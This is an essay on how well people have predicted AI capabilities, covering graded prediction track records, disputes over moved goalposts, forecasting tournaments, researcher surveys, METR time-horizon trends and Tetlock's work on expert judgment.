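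Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed as many as they could in random order, and rated a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their 531 judgements. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as right, or 86%.

The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions behind that 86% and, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found 7% correct. Both scores cover the same predictions, so the whole difference comes from how they were graded. Lenience about dates may explain some of it. Luu noted in an earlier review that the higher count includes 12 predictions that were off by a year or two.

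A much larger collection covers Gary Marcus alone. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The models scored Marcus as more right than wrong on the claims they could check.

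That result is weak. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, the dataset's maker confirmed that no person had verified the scores and that the main set kept no evidence or reasoning for individual verdicts. One reader found that many of the "supported" claims were banal, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Such claims raise the number of supported claims without testing anything Marcus is known for. Another reader suggested linking claims, so that a true claim would earn less credit if Marcus had used it to support a false one.

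The scores for separate topics are more informative, though they have the same weaknesses. The models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations (facts that chatbots make up) as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. The maker also said that Marcus repeated his claim that deep learning is "hitting a wall" more often as the evidence against it grew. If so, he was being stubborn rather than moving the goalposts, because his claim stayed the same.

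Luu's review of Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble, comes closer to documenting moved goalposts. Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", while standing by his existing prediction. According to Luu, he then made fewer dated predictions and more unfalsifiable ones. Luu suspects he was reacting to earlier failures, which is plausible but hard to prove.

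Luu's method has weaknesses too. ChatGPT supplied the list of predictions, and Luu read the posts behind them and dropped predictions that could hardly fail, such as Zitron's that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had scored that one as a failed prediction of collapse, leaving out the second half. Luu also expects the review to contain several errors, because reading so much bad reasoning makes it hard to stay careful.

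Critics of a claim often shorten it in this way. Scott Alexander described Marcus as thinking that GPT's failures "proved" its whole approach was doomed. Marcus objected that he had called them only evidence, and Alexander relayed the objection in *Open Thread 228*. Marcus makes a similar complaint in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he says the scaling debate is only about whether more data and computing power can turn generative AI into AGI. On that reading, a success by a system that combines generative AI with older methods does not count against him. Anyone who judges the shortened version of a claim may accuse the speaker of retreating to a position they held from the start.

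### Seventeen cases

The table sorts some of the best-known cases by outcome. "Met" means that a system did what the speaker or an opponent had named.

| Outcome | Who, and about what | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Met, belief revised | Hofstadter, chess | Gave up the link between chess and general intelligence |
| Met, belief revised | Aaronson, Millennium problems | Accepted the conclusion, but recalled the condition from memory |
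| Met, belief kept for a reason given beforehand | Marcus, picture prompts | Had objected in 2022 that five prompts were too few |
| Met, belief kept for a reason given beforehand | Chollet, first ARC test | Had said a pass need not mean AGI, though he later rated the test lower |
| Met, belief kept for a reason given afterwards | Dreyfus, chess | Treated chess as calculation, after grouping it with problems of judgement |
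| Met, belief kept for a reason given afterwards | Davis and Morgenstern, Winograd schemas | Decided that solving them does not require common sense |
| Met, belief kept for a reason given afterwards | Vitor, picture prompts | Admitted some pessimism, but called the prompts too easy |
| Met, belief kept for a reason given afterwards | Kambhampati, planning | Made an exception for reasoning models after o1's results |
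| Deadline missed | Levy, chess by 1978 | Was right that no program would beat him in time |
| Deadline missed | Simon, chess by 1967 | Was thirty years too early |
| Deadline missed | Hinton, radiologists by 2021 | Admitted the timing was wrong and said he had meant only image analysis |
| Deadline missed | Musk, AI smarter than any person by 2025 | Gave new dates |
| Deadline missed | Amodei, 90% of code | Said later that it had happened "at some places" |
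| Still open | Caplan, economics exams | Changed his mind in 2023 without conceding the bet |
| Still open | Litt, *Annals* papers | Conceded before any such paper appeared |
| Still open | Marcus and Brundage, ten tasks | The bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| No condition stated | Searle, understanding | Said in 1980 that perfect conversation would not persuade him |

A system met the condition in eight of these cases, and in four of the eight the speaker kept the belief for a reason given afterwards. These cases don't establish a 50% rate for the debate as a whole, because the sample is hand-picked and over-represents famous failures, which people retell more often than modest forecasts that came true. Several entries are also open to dispute. Dreyfus and Chollet each gave one reason beforehand and another afterwards, so a different judge could swap how the two are classified without changing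 the total.

Some of the late reasons were better than others. Davis and Morgenstern had some experimental evidence for theirs, and results on new problems later supported Kambhampati's distinction between ordinary language models and reasoning models. Vitor's complaint about the prompts is weaker, because he had accepted the prompts when he made the bet.

The outcome "deadline missed" also omits what a forecaster did next, so it hides some of the goalpost-moving by enthusiasts. Of the four who missed a deadline, all but Simon later changed the claim or its date. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, complains of similar attempts "to redefine 'full self-driving' into existence" when driverless cars failed to arrive in 2020.

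A debate can look as if critics keep moving the goalposts even when none of them does. Suppose that in 2020 ten critics each name a different task that AI cannot do, and AI then masters one task a year. Each critic concedes when their task is mastered and stops writing about it. By 2025 the public hears only from the five whose tasks remain, and the examples in the news have become harder every year. To a reader this would look just like the AI effect, even though all ten critics had kept their word.

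### When a pass should change little

One good reason to keep a belief after a system passes a test is having said beforehand that passing was necessary but not sufficient. For example, anyone who can plan should be able to stack blocks in the right order, so failing at this counts against an ability to plan, but a system that succeeds may still be unable to plan anything else. Chollet took this position about ARC and AGI six months before o3 passed the first version of ARC. Readers can easily check whether a speaker said this by looking at the earlier text.

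But weak evidence adds up. In the earlier example of a weak planning test, one pass raised the critic's belief only from 20% to 27%. Each such pass multiplies the odds that the model can plan by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so five passes on independent tests of the same strength would raise the belief to about 65%. If a critic calls each test insufficient and then forgets it, they are treating weak evidence as no evidence. But if the same trick works on all five tests, the passes are not independent, and together they provide little more evidence than one pass.

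Contamination is another good reason to discount a pass, if the model's results on fresh questions support it. They did when GPT-4 tried the renamed Blocksworld problems, but not when it took Caplan's new exam. Until someone runs such a test, contamination is only a possibility.

However, new questions do not always reveal that a system lacks the skill being tested. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes "shortcut learning", in which a system picks up a statistical pattern that gives the right answers without the skill. If the new questions contain the same pattern, the system will pass those too. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test about the logic of arguments, close to the score of untrained people. They found that it relied on cues such as the word "not". When they balanced the questions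 so that these cues no longer pointed to the answer, BERT did no better than chance.

Mitchell adds that the names of tests can mislead people about what a pass means. She borrows the term "wishful mnemonic" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. By 2021 machines had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark, and journalists reported in headlines that machines understood language better than humans. Mitchell objected that the benchmark tested only a narrow version of that ability. Her objection is fair, but critics could have raised it as soon as they saw the questions, so anyone who accepted the name until a machine passed has less excuse for rejecting it afterwards.

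A system can also pass without any trick and still lack abilities that people with the same skill have, as Deep Blue did. Mitchell calls it a fallacy to see every such success as a step towards general intelligence. She repeats a remark by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The objection is strongest when a critic names the missing ability and shows that the system lacks it. The critic also has to drop the objection if the system later acquires that ability.

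Mitchell wrote that some things that are hard for people are easy for machines, such as solving complex mathematical problems. A critic who agreed with her in 2021 already had a reason not to treat AI's recent proofs as evidence of common sense. But she also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, so the same critic should be impressed that chatbots can now do it.

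People also disagree about whether the accompanying abilities are part of intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports on a workshop at which Dennett contrasted human intelligence with "competence without comprehension". He said that many animals do useful things without knowing why, whereas an intelligent agent can choose sensibly among many methods when no single one works. David Krakauer was more willing to call a system intelligent if it was good at one narrow thing. By his definition, Deep Blue could count as intelligent even though it can't talk about poetry. Someone who uses Krakauer's definition until a machine meets it and then switches to Dennett's has moved the goalposts, but someone who always used Dennett's has not.

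### Do people meet the same standards?

A common reply to all these objections is that critics rarely apply them to people. Students also memorise past papers and use tricks to pass exams, and people often fail at things they know how to do.

In a 2020 article on comparing people and machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone used linguists' distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that a machine that fails a task may likewise have the underlying competence, and that a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar limits.

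In one of Firestone's examples, image-recognition programs label a pattern of coloured static as an animal. People find this absurd, but they can answer "static", while the program has to pick from a fixed list of labels. Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou put people in the program's position by asking them to guess which label it had chosen, and they did much better than chance. This shows that part of the apparent difference came from the rules of the test, though it doesn't prove that people and programs see alike.

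The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two human-centred biases in judging language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when the cause may be a confusing question or too little room to work out the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example, because the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people would do the task differently. A critic can still ask whether the unfamiliar method fails where a person's would not, but the answer has to come from further tests rather than from the difference alone.

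In a passage reprinted in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Scott Alexander reports that a five-year-old scored 73% on Marcus's questions for GPT-3, while GPT-3 scored 63%. He asked whether this meant that the child had a model of the world. One child is far too small a sample to show how five-year-olds do in general. But anyone who thinks that a child who scores 73% has such a model cannot treat a score of 63% as proof that GPT-3 had none.

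It is still reasonable to trust a person's pass sooner than a machine's, because schools have long experience of what students who pass an exam can do afterwards, and a new model has no such history. Critics therefore have a reason to wait before drawing conclusions from a model's pass, but the same reason applies to failures, since nobody knows at first what else a model that fails can do. The reason also weakens as people use the model. After a year of using it in their work, they have much better evidence about its abilities than an exam could give them.

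### Darwiche's charge against his own field

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accused AI researchers of lowering the standard for their own systems. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), he argued that the field had once measured success by how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy, but now measured it by how far the system had risen above 0%.

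Darwiche's main example is machine translation. Early researchers compared programs with human translators and worried that a mistake could cause a political crisis. One of their tests was to translate a sentence from English into Russian and back. By 2017 people mostly used translation programs to get the gist of a web page, and were satisfied with any translation that made sense. Darwiche made the same point about image search, where someone looking for pictures of cats doesn't much mind if a few show dogs.

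The two ways of measuring can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose a program translates 95% of sentences correctly and its mistakes are independent. That is excellent compared with having no translation, but the chance of it translating a 100-sentence treaty without a mistake is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Darwiche called the change "an enabling and positive development" because it had shown that machines could do some useful tasks without the understanding that early researchers had thought necessary. He objected to people who mistook success at the easier task for success at the original one. His charge also covers a whole field over half a century, during which new researchers with different customers replaced the old ones, so the standard could change without any one person changing it, as with the ten critics who each named a task.

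Some of his examples are now out of date. He doubted that the systems of 2017 could match a competent middle-school pupil on science questions. Two years later, Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade science exam. Language models now also translate much better than the programs he described.

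His distinction still matters for software, because Redwood Research's forecasts for 50% and 90% reliability are far apart. An enthusiast can cite the 50% forecast and a critic the 90% forecast when describing the same models. For code, Marcus and Brundage's bet keeps the older, stricter measure.

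## How well did forecasters predict AI capabilities?

Few of the speakers in the seventeen cases gave a probability, so it is hard to measure how wrong the unsuccessful ones were. Several organisations have asked groups of people for numerical forecasts of what AI will do, and enough deadlines have passed to score some of the answers.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.02)², or 0.96. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

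Events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty, so a score of 0.96 on a single question does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast. Over fifty such questions, one surprise would leave the average score at about 0.02. A long list of questions also lets readers check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

### Steinhardt's contest

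In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters made their predictions on the platform Hypermind and competed for a $5,000 prize on each benchmark.

When the forecasters made their predictions, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, reached 68%, when the forecasters had expected 57%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely.

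The MATH result of 50.3% came out on 30 June, the day the forecasts fell due, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters look much better. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the result was near the top quarter of what the group expected for 2026. Carelessness or a bad interface therefore doesn't explain the miss.

The results on the other two benchmarks were less surprising. Programs improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than forecast at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

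Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He found in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Metaculus did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the MMLU score that models reached. Results on only two benchmarks are weak evidence about who forecasts best.

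The contest's rules, which did not allow calculators, also affected how accurate a forecast was judged to be. Within weeks, GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. A forecast of 85% would have been close to that score but badly wrong under the contest's rules.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests on general subjects. They made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

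| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts had 0.84. Christiano, who gave a probability of 8%, did about as well as the experts, while Yudkowsky, who gave 16%, scored 0.71.

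The four results were not independent, because language models that improve faster than expected will beat forecasts on all these tests. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500.

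The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules.

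### Surveys of researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have asked AI researchers several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, so part of the change could come from who answered.

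The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the survey year did. When Grace and colleagues asked when every occupation would be automated, the date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, which is 69 years earlier, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but researchers who gave both answers probably didn't have a consistent picture of the future.

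Researchers in the group's first survey, in 2016, seem to have put two milestones in the wrong order. They expected AI to be able to work in retail by 2031, but not to publish research in top mathematics journals routinely until about 2060. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, while people still staff most shops.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Panelists answer new questions every month, so researchers can follow the same people over time. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

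LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The first such result, on fluid flow, came about a year after the survey.

The forecast of a 60% chance of success by 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't measure the error in timing. If the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of success in the first year is only about 4%. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given that year an even lower chance.

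At the end of 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five of only 15 problems. Earlier models had together already solved three of these, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still wrong by about five years, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

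Opinions about the long run have moved less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, nine months after first doing so. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

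In the same survey, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, assuming it did, was 2050. To answer, experts had to predict each other's opinions as well as AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it presented answers to a question framed this way, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

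### The Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus

Just before Alpöge announced his proof, the Metaculus forecast for when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035. As late as July 2026, it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that the forecast includes outdated predictions because many users don't update theirs. He thinks the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

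AI did no better than people on this question. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". That forecast's Brier score is 0.999. Claude later wrote that its main error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

A single miss like this is weak evidence about AI's general skill at forecasting. In 2022 Steinhardt wrote that AI systems were much worse than people at forecasting, and wondered whether they would improve at it as fast as they had at mathematics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

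After the proof, a betting market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but the new price was an overreaction.

### Trends against opinions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take these people five hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

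In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, had the longest time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period it covered, and every 130.8 days since 2023. A year of growth from January's figure would give about 17 hours at the slower rate and about 33 at the faster. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, which is between those two figures. They estimated the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

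In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, started from this trend and predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) therefore called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Her original forecast now looks better than the correction, although the comparison is rough because METR has replaced many of the tasks and the year is not over. The estimate that changed her mind was also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

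The expert panel predicted a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. If this measure doubles as fast as the 50% measure, METR's two rates give 3.7 and 5.8 hours, so the panel was slightly below even the slower trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

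Experts' mood has been less steady than the trend in AI capabilities. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks kept rising at the faster pace that began with reasoning models in late 2024. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier again in November 2026, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

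Analysts trust the doubling time more than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and a straight line through the whole period treats them as equal.

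### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

A common view is that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers and overestimate how quickly people will adopt it. The best test so far is a survey by AI Digest, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for 421 people, most of whom answered around the end of 2024.

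| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Latest figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
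| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

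Cotra, who came third in this contest, also forecast far too little revenue, about $17 billion, but she overestimated nearly every benchmark, according to her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She noted that her errors were the reverse of the usual view. She forecast revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, but by July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion.

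The survey's other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting independently. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions is a very small sample.

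These forecasters mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their unusual makeup may explain why they didn't underestimate benchmark progress as earlier groups had. Those who expected such machines before 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate.

### Two mixed scorecards

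In January 2026 Cotra also chose ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each by the end of the year. She gave five of them an 80% chance each, and five harder ones a 20% chance each. In August she checked them with help from two AI models, and her verdicts are in Planned Obsolescence.

| Kind of task | Given an 80% chance | Given a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, like a top player: not done |
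| Organising events | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Making films | Four coherent minutes: close | Ten minutes of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | A simple story game: probably done | An excellent one: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

AI progress was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule for events and films. She saw no missing component that would stop an AI from organising a birthday party, but found no clear case of one doing it. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Her overall estimate that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted may therefore overstate its progress at ordinary work.

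On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so slow progress can't prove it wrong.

Brooks expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027. He counted language models as fulfilling this prediction, although they are a form of deep learning. He was too cautious about driverless taxis, expecting no service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo already runs such services. In later reviews, he still wrote that he expected overall progress to be even slower than he had thought in 2018.

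### Checkable tasks and deployment

The common view that forecasters underestimate AI progress on checkable tasks fits mathematics better than it fits other such tasks. Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 tournament, the expert panel and Metaculus all expected slower progress in mathematics than AI made. But progress on altered pictures was slower than forecast, even though a computer can mark those answers as easily as answers to maths problems. The 421 forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether a code repair works. Forecasters seem to have underrated what language models would do in mathematics in particular, and the group that answered most recently had largely stopped making that mistake on benchmarks.

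The second half has much less support. Hinton and Musk expected AI to take over jobs and driving too soon, but they are two outspoken individuals. In the 2022 tournament, both groups overestimated a different technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median expert expected these machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million. The AI revenue forecasts were too low.

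Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment because a few heavy spenders can raise it without much change elsewhere. Evidence from actual work is less favorable to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the tasks AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam made the projections by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

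*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who assumed that a long time horizon on software tasks would carry over to such work would have been too optimistic. That is a mistake about what AI can do, and these weaknesses would slow deployment even if companies adopted every useful system immediately.

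Outcomes that depend on how employers behave would be a better test of deployment forecasts. The expert panel has forecast one such outcome, the share of new employees at 15 leading technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and about 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expects it to stay close to 7% in 2026, 2030 and 2040.

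## How far should expert judgment be trusted, and how can it be tested?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting and checking forecasts from political experts. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. They typically estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and they were no more accurate on their own subjects than on others.

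Gardner and Tetlock (2011) add in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Knowledge helped a little, since the experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But Gardner and Tetlock think an attentive reader of a good newspaper already has most of the knowledge that helps, and that a PhD or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing.

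The better forecasters differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were less sure of themselves and slightly more accurate. Tetlock also calculated how far an unexpected result should have moved each expert's beliefs, and Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the critic should go from 20% to 69% after a model passes a planning test, a typical fox would stop at about 49% and a typical hedgehog at 29%.

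### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock's book also lists the defences that experts used after a forecast failed. Three of them are common in arguments about AI:

- "I was almost right." An expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point out that the 1995 referendum nearly went that way. Amodei's remark that AI was writing 90% of the code "at least at some places" is a defence of this kind.
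- "Only the timing was off." Hinton said this about radiologists.
- "The conditions were not met." The expert says that the forecast applied only in certain circumstances, which never arose. Kambhampati's group did something similar when it decided that o1 was not an LLM, so that its success left the claim about LLMs standing.

Any of these can be true. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with such statements much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. If people noticed near misses impartially, experts who were right would say just as often that they had almost been wrong. David Levy did say something like this after he won his chess bet.

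The defence that only the timing was wrong is also weaker for some forecasts than for others. If someone predicts only that a thing will happen by a certain date, admitting that the date was wrong means admitting that the whole forecast was wrong.

Many experts in the study also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, according to Collins.

### Which experts, and on what?

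In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged governments to heed the "scientists and experts" who had just warned that AI might cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented a divided field as united. He also didn't say what these people were expert in.

Most of these experts know how present AI systems work, but that knowledge is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. Yann LeCun helped develop the methods behind language models and was still wrong about whether they could learn that objects on a table move with it. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that AGI is still hypothetical, so we can't know with certainty what it would be like, even if we understand today's systems in detail.

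Mathematicians and radiologists know what their work consists of. Radiologists could have told Hinton that reading images takes up only part of their day. Litt was nearly right about how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would go, but he badly misjudged when it would come. This suggests relying on experts to write tests and judge results more than to predict dates. Kevin Buzzard's four questions, for example, let other people check the Riemann proof without trusting anyone's opinion of AI.

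Forecasting is another separate skill, but superforecasters were even more surprised than the AI experts by the Olympiad gold medals. Someone can also be good at forecasting technology and poor at forecasting its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of his main opponents, calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which he conceded.

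A forecast that needs all this knowledge should therefore come from several people. An engineer can describe the system, a specialist can say what counts as success, and a group of forecasters can estimate the date from trends. Their records of earlier forecasts are better evidence of their judgment than their titles.

### Who gains from being believed?

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't. For example, only Anthropic's staff could check a claim about how much of its code AI wrote. But the value of AI company employees' jobs and shares depends on what investors expect of AI, so the people best placed to check such a claim also gain if others believe it.

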